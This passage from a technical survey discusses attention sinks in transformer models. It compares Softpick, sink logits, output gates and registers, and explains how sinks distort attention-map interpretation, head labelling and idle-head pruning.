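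When a row need not sum to one, its weights are no longer shares of a fixed total. A softmax weight of 0.6 is always 60 percent of the row's total, but a sigmoid weight of 0.9 may be almost the whole total or a small part of it. Suppose b is −7 and every irrelevant token has a score of 0, which gives it a weight of about 0.0009. A hundred such tokens add up to 0.09, but 10,000 add up to about 9, ten times the weight of a single matching token at 0.9. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, all 10,000 cells would look blank. Their combined effect depends on how far their value vectors cancel out, and trained heads may avoid the problem with lower scores or a bias that varies with length. ReLU weights have no upper limit, so the maximum of their colour scale is arbitrary.

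Dividing each row by its total turns the weights back into shares, but it discards information about how active the head was, as it did with the sink logit. An all-zero row cannot be rescaled this way because its total is zero.

Independent weights are also easier to compare. In softmax attention, one token's weight can fall because another token's score rose. In sigmoid attention, each weight depends only on the two tokens' query and key, so equal weights always correspond to equal scores. Gu and colleagues attribute sinks at least partly to the dependence between weights that softmax creates. They trained language models of up to 1 billion parameters with sigmoid attention and found no sinks. *Softpick* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2025) reports that the sinks came back when Gu and colleagues normalised the weights again.

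Ran-Milo's trigger task, in which a head averages tokens at a trigger and stays idle elsewhere, gives the clearest comparison because it has an exact solution. With ReLU attention, the queries and keys can produce a constant positive score at the trigger and zero everywhere else. The average includes the trigger but not BOS, so if the trigger is at position 8, its row has a weight of 1/7 on each of the seven tokens from position 2 to position 8. All other rows are blank, so the map shows exactly when the head acts and which tokens it uses.

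Ran-Milo also trained models on sequences of 16 tokens. Over 1,000 test sequences with the trigger at position 8, a softmax model with one layer and one head put nearly all its attention on BOS at every position except the trigger, with almost no variation. The matching ReLU model solved the task about as well and put almost no attention on BOS. The same contrast appeared in models with two layers of two heads each and four layers of four heads each, except that one head in the largest softmax model had no sink, which the theorem for deeper models allows.

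The single-layer proof extends beyond softmax to any attention rule in which each row's total stays above a fixed positive amount and adding a token never raises another token's weight. It does not cover sink logits or ReLU attention, because their row totals can fall to almost zero. It also does not cover output gates, whose rows do sum to one, because the gate can suppress the output afterwards. In this task, the attending token is itself the trigger, so the gate has the information to do this.

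Clipped softmax, one of the alternatives that Fesser and colleagues review, also removes the requirement that attention rows sum to one. It stretches the softmax weights to a range slightly wider than 0 to 1, then sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. If the stretched range runs from −0.03 to 1, any original weight below about 0.029 becomes zero. A head can then stay idle by spreading its attention evenly over 100 tokens, because each weight is 0.01 before stretching and becomes zero after clipping.

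### Softpick

Zuhri and colleagues designed Softpick to allow zeros while keeping most of the training behaviour of softmax. Its formula is

weight(i, j) = max(0, exp(score(i, j)) − 1) / Σₖ |exp(score(i, k)) − 1|

Tokens with negative scores get no weight but still add to the denominator. They therefore still receive gradients during training, and the row can sum to anything from zero to one.

Suppose "The", "cat" and "sat" have scores of −1, 0.5 and −2. Ordinary softmax would give them weights of 0.17, 0.77 and 0.06. Softpick gives them 0, 0.30 and 0. If "cat" also had a negative score, every weight in the row would be zero.

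A token with zero weight in this map can still change the length of the head's output, though not its direction. If "sat" were hidden from the head, for example, the weight on "cat" would rise from 0.30 to 0.51 because the denominator would shrink.

This effect grows with the length of the text. A token with a score of 5 gets a weight of about 0.60 among 100 tokens with strongly negative scores, and about 0.015 among 10,000. The gate from a sink logit tends instead to open as irrelevant tokens accumulate. Zuhri and colleagues call the shrinking of weights "underscoring" and suspect that it weakens retrieval from long texts. Despite its sparser maps, softpick did not consistently improve on softmax in a test of finding a passkey in a long text. At 1,983 tokens, for example, the softpick model found 91 percent of the keys and the softmax model found 97 percent.

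The effect on sinks was much clearer. Zuhri and colleagues trained models with 340 million and 1.8 billion parameters. With softmax, 63 percent of heads in the smaller model and 15 percent in the larger one had a first-token sink, by the usual threshold of 0.3. With Softpick, no head in either model had one, and more than 95 percent of the attention weights were exactly zero.

The published maps, which cover three short texts, show no first-token stripes either. One head in the tenth layer of the smaller softmax model attended mostly to the first token. The head in the same position in the Softpick model was completely blank on one text and attended to a few specific tokens on the other two.

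Zuhri and colleagues also compared several designs in short training runs of 10,000 steps, all with 340 million parameters.

| Attention rule | Heads with a first-token sink (%) | Weights that are exactly zero (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 34.89 | 0.16 |
| Softmax with a sink logit fixed at 0 | 16.36 | 0.12 |
| Softmax with a learned sink logit | 8.78 | 0.05 |
| Softmax with an output gate | 2.00 | 0.73 |
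| Softmax over non-negative scores only | 25.60 | 60.70 |
| Softpick | 0.00 | 92.74 |

Taking the softmax over non-negative scores produces many zeros, but the remaining weights still sum to one. A quarter of the heads kept a sink, so a sparse attention map is not necessarily free of sinks.

The percentages in the middle column are not fully comparable because they use raw weights. If a Softpick row has a low total, the first token's raw weight can be small even when it makes up most of the row, so a sink can be missed. The same can happen with a sink logit. Rows under an output gate always sum to one, so the gate's 2 percent can't come from low totals. Measuring the first token's share of each non-zero row would make the comparison fairer.

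Softpick matched softmax on most benchmarks at 340 million parameters but did worse on all of them at 1.8 billion. On the easy science questions of ARC, for instance, the larger softpick model scored 68.6 percent and the softmax model 72.7 percent. One possible cause is dead heads, which Zuhri and colleagues defined as heads whose output is practically zero for at least 95 percent of tokens. At the end of training, 9 percent of heads in the smaller softpick model and 21 percent in the larger one were dead.

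Removing these heads raised perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 20.9 to 21.5 in the larger model, but from 26.5 to 65.4 in the smaller one. Some heads in the smaller model were therefore very important even though they were silent almost all the time, so a blank attention map on a handful of texts is weak evidence that a head is useless.

### Are the maps more interpretable?

Zuhri and colleagues describe Softpick's maps as easier to interpret, and suggest that heads inactive until triggered are easier to identify and safe to prune. The zeros make inactivity easier to see, but the result for the smaller model is evidence against pruning heads just because they are usually inactive. The paper doesn't test whether the remaining weights identify the tokens that matter. It suggests using the maps for attention rollout, which multiplies the maps of successive layers to trace information back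 to the input. Rollout normally assumes each row sums to one, so it would need adjusting for rows with different totals.

Qiu and colleagues measured sinks, training stability and benchmark performance in gated models, but did not claim to have tested attention maps as explanations. Ran-Milo says one reason to remove sinks is that they distort attention-based analysis, but the experiments test only whether the sinks disappear.

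A direct test would be to train matched models with softmax, output gates and Softpick, then remove the tokens ranked highest in each model's attention map, as Cunningham and Muça Cirone did for ordinary models. The gated model's weights would have to include the gate, since idle and active queries count equally in its raw rows. The ordinary model should also be scored with contribution weights, because a redesigned model's map justifies retraining only if it beats the best map already available from the ordinary one.

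## Dedicated sink tokens and registers

Designers can also give the model an extra token to attend to, without modifying softmax or the head's output. The attention map still has a sink column and its rows still sum to one, but the analyst knows in advance which column to drop, and that column does not correspond to any part of the text or image. This changes little in a language model that starts every text with BOS, because BOS has no content of its own. It matters more in models that have no such marker and use content tokens as sinks, as many vision transformers do.

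### High-norm patches

The usual attention map of a vision transformer shows how much [CLS], the token that represents the whole image, attends to each patch. In DINO, a model trained without labels, these maps roughly outline the main object. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) found that the maps of DINO's successor, DINOv2, had bright spots scattered over empty background. The maps of DeiT-III, trained on labelled images, and OpenCLIP, trained to match images with captions, had them too.

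The spots fell on patches whose final vectors were about ten times as long as the others. These made up 2.37 percent of patches in the largest DINOv2 model. They became distinct around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. Only the three largest of six model sizes had them. They tended to closely resemble their neighbours, as patches of plain sky do.

Darcet and colleagues then trained simple linear models to predict various things from the vector of a single patch.

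| Predicted from one patch | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|
| Its position in the image (accuracy, %) | 41.7 | 22.8 |
| Its original pixels (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| The type of aircraft in the image (accuracy, %) | 17.1 | 79.1 |

High-norm patches contain less information about their own part of the image and much more about the image as a whole. Darcet and colleagues infer that the model identifies patches that add little information and reuses them to store information about the whole image. If so, a bright spot on the attention map does not mean [CLS] attended to that piece of background, because the vector at that position no longer describes it.

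### Registers

"Vision Transformers Need Registers" proposes preventing high-norm patches by adding registers, learned tokens that join the patches at the input and that the model discards at the end. Retraining DeiT-III, OpenCLIP and DINOv2 with four registers each eliminated the high-norm patches and raised the computation by less than 2 percent. In DINOv2, the registers had the high norms instead. A single register was enough to clear the visible spots from DINOv2's attention maps.

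The registers also took over the high-norm patches' role in storing information. In a model with one register, a linear classifier identified aircraft from the register with 71.1 percent accuracy, close to the 73.3 percent from high-norm patches in the matching model without registers. Accuracy from ordinary patches hardly changed (15.5 percent without the register and 14.5 percent with it).

Darcet and colleagues used both example maps and object discovery as evidence. They ran LOST, a program that finds objects by comparing patches with one another, on the VOC 2007 photographs and counted how often it located an object correctly.

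| Model | Without registers (%) | With registers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 11.7 | 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 38.8 | 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 35.3 | 55.4 |

The original DINO scores 61.9 percent. OpenCLIP did slightly worse with registers on this dataset and the two others tested, although Darcet and colleagues write that registers help all three models.

These scores are only indirect evidence about attention maps, because LOST doesn't use the attention weights. It compared the patches' keys in DINOv2 and their value vectors in the other two models. Using values may explain the OpenCLIP result. Without registers, OpenCLIP's high-norm patches stood out in the keys and queries but not in the values, apparently because the value matrix maps them to almost nothing. Such patches attract attention but add little to the output, as in a no-op. Value-weighted attention should therefore remove many of the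 spots from OpenCLIP's maps without retraining.

Registers seem to improve the information in the patches. Fesser and colleagues trained ViT-L models with and without four registers, using three random seeds for each. Registers raised the average score for labelling image regions in VOC12 from 0.438 to 0.499 but left accuracy on ImageNet, where the task is to name the main object, at about 69.3 percent. Models with both registers and per-head output gates scored 0.524 on VOC12, higher than models with either alone.

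### Registers without retraining

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) showed how to add a register to a model that has already been trained. The researchers first looked for the source of the high-norm patches. In OpenCLIP, these patches appeared right after layer 6's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Strong attention to the patches appeared afterward. Fewer than ten of that layer's neurons were consistently very active on these patches.

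The method finds such "register neurons" by averaging each early neuron's activation at the high-norm positions over many images and keeping the neurons with the highest averages (10 in OpenCLIP, 45 in DINOv2). It then adds an extra token, initially all zeros. As the model runs, the method copies each register neuron's highest activation to the extra token and sets that neuron to zero everywhere else. The high-norm vector then forms at the extra token, and [CLS] attends to it there. Doing the same with randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

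OpenCLIP classified images as well with the extra token as without it. But when Jiang and colleagues suppressed the register neurons without moving their activity to the extra token, its accuracy on ImageNet dropped by about 20 percent. The model therefore needs a sink, but the sink doesn't have to be at a particular patch.

They also moved the long vectors onto chosen patches. CLIP can misclassify an object if someone writes a different word on it, and this happened in 50.5 percent of their test images. Moving the long vectors onto the patches with the writing cut the rate to 7.5 percent, about the same as painting over the writing (7.6 percent). This is stronger evidence than the linear classifiers gave that a patch loses its own content when it becomes a sink. Registers keep the sink off the patches, so a patch's column is more likely to represent that part of the image.

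### Clean maps and the model's evidence

Jiang and colleagues also scored the maps against hand-drawn outlines in 4,276 ImageNet images. They averaged the last layer's [CLS] attention over all heads and split each map into object and background. Overlap (mean intersection over union) measures how well these two regions match the outlines, and pixel accuracy is the share of pixels assigned to the correct region.

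| Model | Overlap | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 38.3 | 87.6 |
| DINOv2, trained registers | 33.9 | 91.4 |
| DINOv2, register added afterwards | 38.9 | 87.6 |
| OpenCLIP | 34.7 | 76.0 |
| OpenCLIP, register added afterwards | 40.0 | 74.2 |

The measurements are much less clear than the pictures. Trained registers lowered the overlap and raised the pixel accuracy. The added register raised the overlap and lowered the pixel accuracy in OpenCLIP, but barely changed either in DINOv2. The DINOv2 model with trained registers came from a separate training run, so some of its difference may be due to chance.

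Even a clear gain would show only that the maps match human outlines better, which makes them more plausible. If a model recognised boats mainly by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and score badly. Testing faithfulness would require a removal test like Cunningham and Muça Cirone's, applied to patches in models with and without registers.

*ViT-5* (2026) describes a vision transformer with four registers. It reports that registers suppress background artifacts and help [CLS] attend to meaningful regions, but attributes the model's cleaner feature maps to the registers and a new position encoding together. The model encodes position by rotating queries and keys. When only the patches' vectors were rotated, a register's similarity to a patch depended partly on the patch's position, so the designers gave the registers their own rotations. In a model without this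 correction, a register's share of an attention row may vary across the image for reasons unrelated to the image's content.

Researchers usually leave registers out of attention maps, a practice described in *AGNFormer I* (2026), which reconstructs the light spectra of active galaxies. When a map averages over heads, as in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), the result depends on whether the analyst rescales the remaining weights. For example, if one head gives 90 percent of its attention to registers and another gives 10 percent, dropping the register columns without rescaling makes the second head count nine times as much as the first. If the analyst rescales each head's remaining weights to sum to one, both heads count equally, even if the first is idle.

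### What the register columns contain

Dropping the register columns is safe only if the registers add little to the output. Fesser and colleagues checked this in DINOv2-Giant with four registers. The registers took nearly all of the sink attention that had gone to patches and [CLS]. Most of these sinks were no-ops, but a smaller group were broadcasts, and a map without register columns omits what the broadcasts add to the output.

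How much an analyst loses depends on whether those contributions vary with the image. The aircraft test suggests that they could, since a register's vector contains a lot of information about the image. Registers also attend to the patches. If a register attends to a dog in one layer and [CLS] attends to that register in a later layer, information about the dog can reach [CLS] through a column that the map leaves out. Darcet and colleagues show example maps in which different registers attend to different objects in the same scene.

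Other evidence suggests that much of what registers add is constant across images. Fesser and colleagues swapped sink values between images and found that broadcast sinks added largely the same content each time. Jiang and colleagues merged DINOv2's four trained registers into one artificial token, keeping only the most extreme value in each coordinate. This token's contribution to the other tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.834 with that of the four registers. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the registers' main role may be to hold a few very large activations, but that the registers probably do something else too.

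These findings are compatible, because a token can store information that later heads don't read. But the value swaps measured changes in the patches, so they don't rule out that [CLS] reads image-specific information from registers. An analyst can drop a register's column in heads where its value vector is short, and keep and label it in other heads. For registers that remain, the map should also include their rows in earlier layers, which show the patches they attended to.

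### Sink tokens in language models

Language models that generate text from left to right have less need of a dedicated sink token because the first token already serves as one. The GPT-2 model that Sun and colleagues trained with a sink token still had massive activations, so the added token seems to have acted as another beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token rather than giving attention a new way to do nothing.

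Diffusion language models start from a row of mask tokens and fill them in over many steps, with every token able to attend to every other. No position is permanently first or free of content, so the sink moves from step to step, often to a token that is still masked. An analyst who wants to drop the sink's column has to find it again at each step.

In *One Token Is Enough*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared the value vectors of 10,000 moving sinks with those of 10,000 other tokens. The average length was 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for other tokens in the model LLaDA, and 3.15 and 7.79 in Dream. The ratios of 0.31 and 0.40 suggest that the sinks act as no-ops, but they lie between the cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.5 that Fesser and colleagues used for vision transformers. These averages could also come from a mixture of the two kinds of sink.

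Their solution is a sink token that every other token can attend to but that can attend only to itself. Unlike a register, which can collect information from the image, this token receives none from the text, so its value vector in a given layer and head is the same for every text. Dropping its column from the attention matrix can therefore hide a constant contribution or a tag that marks which tokens attended to it, but not information gathered from other tokens.

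The token helped on most benchmarks. In models with 0.5 billion parameters, it raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, from 35.2 to 48.9 percent. With 1.5 billion parameters and more training, accuracy rose less, from 59.5 to 61.3 percent. A few scores fell, such as the smaller model's score on questions about social situations (from 40.3 to 37.8).

In variations on the smaller model, HellaSwag accuracy was 48.2 percent with the token at the end of the text, 48.5 with four tokens, and 48.8 with one token whose value vector was fixed at zero in every layer. The benefit therefore comes from having a fixed place to send attention, not from a vector that the token adds. Gu and colleagues found the same in ordinary language models with a learned key and a zero value. The zero-value version is the best of these designs for reading attention maps, because its column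 contributes nothing by construction.

In the middle layers, the new token received a large share of the attention and had a much shorter value vector than other tokens. This pattern was weaker in the first and last few layers. Zhang, Xie and colleagues did not count how many moving sinks remained, so an analyst should still check for high attention on masked tokens, especially in the outer layers.

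### Removing image sinks from vision-language models

A vision-language model can have sinks among both its text tokens and its image tokens. A vision encoder produces the image tokens, and a language model reads them along with the question. High-norm image tokens from the encoder can appear as bright spots in the language model's attention maps. When Jiang and colleagues added a register to the encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, these spots disappeared and the model's average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. In one example, the cleaner map showed that the model had located the wrong person when asked about the man closest to the camera.

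*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* found that in many newer vision-language models, the language model mostly determines whether image sinks appear. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B use the same vision encoder with different language models, but image sinks took 2 percent of the attention within the image in the first and 24 percent in the second. Adding a register to the vision encoder might therefore leave many of these sinks in place.

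The study tested ten models on V*, a set of questions about small objects in images, each marked with a box. It defined an image sink as a token outside the box that received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly across the image. Replacing the question with a generic prompt left the set of sinks almost unchanged, so the models were not attending to them to find the answer.

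Because the sinks' keys resemble that of the text sink (usually the first token), the researchers could remove a sink by changing only the part of its key that lies along the text sink's direction. With u as the text sink's key scaled to length one, the new key is

key′(j) = key(j) − (⟨key(j), u⟩ − median) × u

where the median is taken over all the image tokens' values of ⟨key, u⟩. The edited token then attracts no more attention along this direction than a typical image token does. Its query and value vector stay the same. The edit applies only to tokens whose keys, after subtracting the average image key, have a cosine above 0.5 with the text sink's, and it skips any layer where more than 2 percent of image tokens qualify.

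The table gives the results before and after the edit for the four models that had strong image sinks and let every layer attend to the whole input.

| Model | Text sink's share of attention | Most-attended image token in the box (%) | Accuracy (%) | Same answer as before (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.57 → 0.67 | 0 → 47 | 73 → 73 | 99 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.54 → 0.68 | 0 → 41 | 73 → 73 | 98 |
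| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.44 → 0.65 | 0 → 72 | 71 → 68 | 94 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.40 → 0.51 | 0 → 16 | 50 → 50 | 97 |

The freed attention went to the text sink, which is why the study calls it "borrowed". Attention to the object did not rise. The object often became the most-attended part of the image only because the sinks no longer outranked it.

The answers barely changed because the exchange replaced one small contribution with a similar one. The image sinks' value vectors were less than a tenth as long as a typical image token's, and their cosine with the text sink's value vector was 0.7 to 0.8. Removing the sinks' contribution hardly changed the direction of the heads' outputs (the cosine between the outputs with and without it was at least 0.98). In two of the models, the researchers applied the edit at every step of reasoning up to 192 tokens long, and the predicted probabilities did not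 drift further from the original as the text went on.

The edit fails in some models. In Gemma-4, it changed the output noticeably and didn't remove the sinks from the attention map. With a large image, the text sink falls outside the window of the model's sliding-window layers. Shrinking the image so that the whole prompt fitted in the window reduced the strongest image token's attention to between a fifth and a third of its previous level, and 37 to 49 percent of the attention went to the text before the image. The image sinks therefore seem to replace a text sink that the layer can't reach, although the smaller image was also less detailed, which may have contributed to the change. Their columns should stay in the map because these image tokens also supply most of those layers' output.

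In Qwen3-VL-2B, which has only weak image sinks, accuracy fell from 68 to 61 percent. The edit created a new sink in the second layer, which received almost 1,000 times as much attention as it would if attention were spread evenly. Leaving the first quarter of the layers unedited restored nearly all the lost accuracy. A rule for cleaning maps can produce a sink, so it needs to be checked in each model.

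### Cropping, grounding and pruning

Many programs use attention maps to decide which parts of an image matter. Those that crop the image are especially vulnerable to sinks because they depend on the single most-attended region. The study tested a method that crops this region from the original image when the model is uncertain about its next word, then shows that region to the model again. Across the 28 combinations of model and benchmark tested with both maps, cropping raised accuracy by an average of 4.1 points with the cleaned map and 2.9 with the raw one. In models without strong sinks, the two maps gave nearly the same crops.

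Accuracy is only a rough measure of the map's quality. Qwen3-VL-8B's raw-map crops usually missed the object, yet they raised its accuracy on V* by 2.1 points, compared with 3.7 for the cleaned map. A crop can also raise accuracy by giving the model more detail than it had at first. All three Qwen3-VL models improved significantly on very large images, where they had initially received about a third of the pixels, but not on V*, where the image already fitted.

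Grounding, or locating the object that a question or answer refers to, depends heavily on which layer the attention map comes from. At the layer where Qwen3-VL-8B's image sinks were strongest, the image token that received the most attention was never on the object. In the raw map from its best layer, that token was on the object in 80 percent of images. Choosing a middle layer can therefore give much of the benefit of cleaning the map, but finding the best layer requires images with the objects already marked. Choosing a different layer also doesn't help in every model, since Pixtral-12B's raw map never located the object at any layer.

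Pruning saves computation by discarding the image tokens with the least attention, and it is much less sensitive to sinks. On V*, Qwen3-VL-8B has about four image sinks among about 3,300 image tokens, so keeping a quarter of the tokens wastes only four of about 825 places on sinks. The researchers ranked tokens by the raw map and by the cleaned map and kept the top half or quarter. The model gave the same answers in every case, even when the cleaned ranking discarded the sinks. Discarding sinks would be risky in Gemma-4, which relies on what its image sinks add.

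## Sorting heads by function

Researchers use attention maps to sort heads as well as tokens. An analyst can use a label such as "previous-token head" to decide where to start looking, but the label comes from the same rows of attention weights that the sink dominates.

### Labels from attention patterns

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, labels heads by running the model on 2,000 artificial sequences of 256 tokens. Each sequence contains a pair of tokens A B once and ends with a second A. The label depends on where the head attends from that final A. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the final A, a duplicate-token head to the earlier A, and an induction head to B. A head that attends to the first token is labelled a sink. Two other labels cover attention to the current token and to its near neighbours.

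Retrieval heads fetch a particular fact from earlier in the text, so finding them takes a different test. Xu trained a small model on stories that sometimes contained a codeword and later asked for it. Four heads in the first layer gave 14 to 27 percent of their attention to the codeword, and zeroing their outputs cut the model's accuracy from 84 to 15 percent.

Xu assigns labels by computing each head's selectivity for each kind of target:

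selectivity = attention to the target positions × (T − k)

Here T is the number of tokens and k is the number of targets, so a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 1 for a single target. A head takes the label with its highest selectivity, as long as that is at least 30. In a sequence of 256 tokens with one target, this threshold corresponds to only about 12 percent of the row. (Some published selectivities run into the millions, although this formula can't exceed 255. The software apparently divides by the attention that the other positions actually receive, in which case the threshold is about 11 percent.)

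Different procedures can give the same head different labels. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) rescored the heads of GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues had labelled earlier. All three heads that Wang and colleagues had labelled as previous-token heads kept that label, but only two of the four induction heads kept theirs.

### How sink mass distorts the scores

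Suppose an induction head gives 90 percent of its attention to the first token, 9 percent to the token it should copy and 1 percent to the rest of a 256-token sequence. Its selectivity is about 230 for the first token and 23 for induction, so the analyst labels it a sink head. If the analyst deletes the first column and rescales the row, the same head scores about 230 for induction.

Entropy, which can separate focused heads from diffuse ones, has a similar problem. With a sink mass of α,

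entropy(row) = h(α) + (1 − α) × entropy(renormalised row)

where h(α) = −α log α − (1 − α) log(1 − α). At a sink mass of 0.9, the pattern among ordinary tokens has only a tenth of its usual effect on the total. A head that spreads its remaining attention over 100 tokens then looks as focused as an even spread over 2.2 tokens, and a head that puts it all on one token looks like a spread over 1.4. Without the sink, the figures are 100 and 1.

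Sinks also distort clusters based on the similarity of heads' attention maps. Suppose two heads each give 90 percent of a row to the sink and the remaining 10 percent to a single token, which differs between the heads. Their rows have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the sink included and zero without it. The clusters may therefore mostly show which heads were idle, attending mainly to the sink, on the chosen text.

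Deleting the sink's column doesn't fully solve this, because idle rows then count as much as active ones. Suppose a head is fully active at 5 queries out of 100, where it gives 90 percent of its attention to the induction target. At the other 95 its implicit gate is 0.02, and the little attention that doesn't go to the sink falls on irrelevant tokens. Its average attention to the target is 0.045, with or without rescaling. Weighting each rescaled row by its gate gives a better score:

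gate-weighted score = Σᵢ weight(i, target) / Σᵢ gate(i)

The result for this head is about 0.65. The formula also works with a sink logit, but with a per-head output gate, the analyst first has to multiply each weight by the gate.

### The same head, active and idle

A head may behave differently at different tokens, so a single label can mislead even when the score behind it is accurate. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied how a language model handles off-by-one addition, where every answer is one too high. Many of the heads responsible for this behaviour attended to BOS, mostly at positions that had no causal role in the task. Averaging their attention over the whole prompt could make them look like sink heads.

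A head's behaviour can also change with the type of text. One Llama 2-7B head attends mostly to the first token in Wikipedia prose but has a more varied attention pattern on code. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, note that zeroing a head that is idle on Wikipedia text doesn't change the model's loss on that text, but can have a different effect on code from GitHub.

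Other heads seem to have two functions. One head in Pythia 410M has a selectivity of 287 for the first token and 124 for induction, so Xu's procedure labels it a sink. Yet removing it alone halved the model's accuracy on the induction test. To avoid missing such heads, Xu recommends screening every head for the function of interest, whatever its main label. In Pythia 410M, this screening found 11 heads with an induction selectivity of at least 50, and removing all of them reduced accuracy from 3.7 percent to zero.

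### Counting and filtering sink heads

The number of sink heads depends heavily on the criterion. Nearly every head in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B has a sink by Gu and colleagues' threshold of 0.3 for mean attention to the first token. Xu's label is stricter in one way, because the first token must also be the head's strongest target. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), a companion paper, reports that 43 to 78 percent of heads meet this definition in models with about 1 billion active parameters. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* gives a range of 54 percent (Pythia 1B) to 78 percent (OLMo 1B) for the same class of model, so the lower end is uncertain. In a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, only 20 percent of heads were sink heads.

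None of Xu's models had sink heads in the first two layers, but Gemma 7B has one, the apostrophe head, in its first layer.

Because sinks are so common, some studies filter them out before looking for anything else. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of Pythia training checkpoints from just before and just after a model could do a task. They copied each head's attention map from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, measured the change in the probability of the correct answer, and counted the 16 heads with the largest change as causal. In early checkpoints, many of the top heads were sinks.

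The obvious filter discards a head if every token gives its highest weight to the first one. Baherwani and colleagues found that this missed heads that were still turning into sinks. Their rule instead discards a head if its attention to the first token rises for every query in the sample between the two checkpoints. (The first token itself must be an exception, since all its attention already goes to itself.)

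The rule sets no minimum size for the rise, so it would discard a head that learned a useful pattern if its attention to the first token also rose slightly at every token. It would keep an established sink head whose attention to the first token fell slightly at just one token. The paper's figures for chance overlap between sets of heads imply that the filter left roughly 120 to 270 of Pythia 410M's 384 heads, depending on the training run.

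The filter also removes heads that had done well on the causal test, to focus on interpretable patterns. Copying a sink pattern into the earlier checkpoint changed the answer's probability, perhaps because part of learning the task was learning which heads should contribute little. The remaining list shows which readable patterns mattered but omits other heads that did. The list also varied between examples of the same copying task, whose sets of 16 heads had only 6 in common on average.

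### Finding idle heads

An attention sink is only one sign of an idle head. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared six measures for identifying idle heads. Two use the attention weights (high attention to the first token, or low entropy), two use the value vectors (a small norm at the first token, or a small average norm), and two use the head's output (a small norm at the last token, or a small average norm). They tried each measure with and without dividing it by the layer's average.

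For each input, they used each measure to choose which heads to zero, and found how many they could zero while the model's MMLU score stayed within 1 percent of the original. The table compares first-token attention with the best of the other measures for each model.

| Model | Heads removed by first-token attention (%) | Heads removed by the best other measure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56 | 17.11 |
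| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.01 | 10.97 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.46 | 19.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.25 | 7.54 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04 | 9.88 |
| Average of 14 models | 4.61 | 12.18 |

The averages overstate how well the alternatives work, because the last column uses the best of 11 measures for each model, chosen after seeing the results. But one measure, average output length relative to the layer, ranked first in 8 of the 14 models and in the top three in 13. It makes sense that output length works better, because a head can also be idle when it attends to several tokens with short value vectors.

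The measures mostly pick different heads. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set each measure to flag about 10 percent of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than a fifth of the heads chosen by output length were also chosen by first-token attention.

First-token attention was also unstable across tasks. Flagging 15 percent of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct required a threshold of 0.077 on MMLU and 0.265 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The flagged heads were mostly in later layers on MMLU, but many were in early layers on PIQA. With output length, the thresholds were 0.457 on MMLU and 0.435 on PIQA, and the layers of the flagged heads hardly changed. The 0.077 threshold also means that most of this model's heads weren't first-token sinks on MMLU, which helps explain why first-token attention did so badly there.

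Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, are more positive about first-token attention. They removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing a head with a high BOS sink score barely affected MMLU accuracy in any of the models, but removing one with a low score sometimes lowered it.

These results are compatible because a high sink score can be good evidence that a head is dispensable on MMLU even if many dispensable heads have low scores. Sok and colleagues compared their score with pruning methods that use the size of weights and activations, but not with output length, so neither study shows whether sink score or output length is the better guide for these three models.

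Removing one head at a time can miss heads that back each other up. In Xu's codeword test, the model still scored at least 60 percent after losing any one of the four retrieval heads, but only 15 percent after losing all four. Sok and colleagues also removed many heads together, and the effect depended on the task. Pruning 12.5 percent of Qwen3-4B by sink score lowered its accuracy on MMLU only from 70.1 to 69.0 percent, but on the GSM8K maths problems from 86.1 to 31.7. In Gemma-3-4B, MMLU fell from 59.7 to 59.4 and GSM8K from 39.2 to 26.3. Small errors can build up on GSM8K because it needs many correct steps in a row, while MMLU needs only one short answer. Some of these heads may also be idle on multiple-choice questions and active during longer reasoning.

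The pruning methods can rank differently on perplexity and accuracy. At a pruning ratio of 25 percent, Llama-3.1-8B had a worse perplexity with the sink score (20.55) than with Wanda-SP, a method that uses activations (10.75). But its average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was higher with the sink score (63.1 percent, compared with 57.2). Researchers who call a head idle therefore need to state the text, the task and the measure they used.

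### Idle heads in models with explicit sinks and gates

Sok and colleagues point out that their score could fail in a model with a sink in the softmax denominator, because every head might score low. They leave open whether heads in such a model would stop being idle or would just use the new sink to stay idle.

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* scores each head's importance by its average gate over all tokens, using the implicit gate where there is no output gate. It compares LLaMA-3.1-8B (ordinary softmax attention), gpt-oss-20B (sink logits) and Qwen3-Next (output gates). In all three, a few heads scored high and many scored very low.

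The paper also trained matched models of 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters with each design. It measured how unevenly each layer used its heads by dividing the standard deviation of their importance scores by the mean. This imbalance grew during training and then levelled off for every size and design. It rose fastest with output gates, probably because a gated head can shut down from the first step of training. An ordinary head first has to build a sink and shrink its value vector. Heads therefore still go idle in models with explicit sinks or gates, although their idleness is easier to measure.

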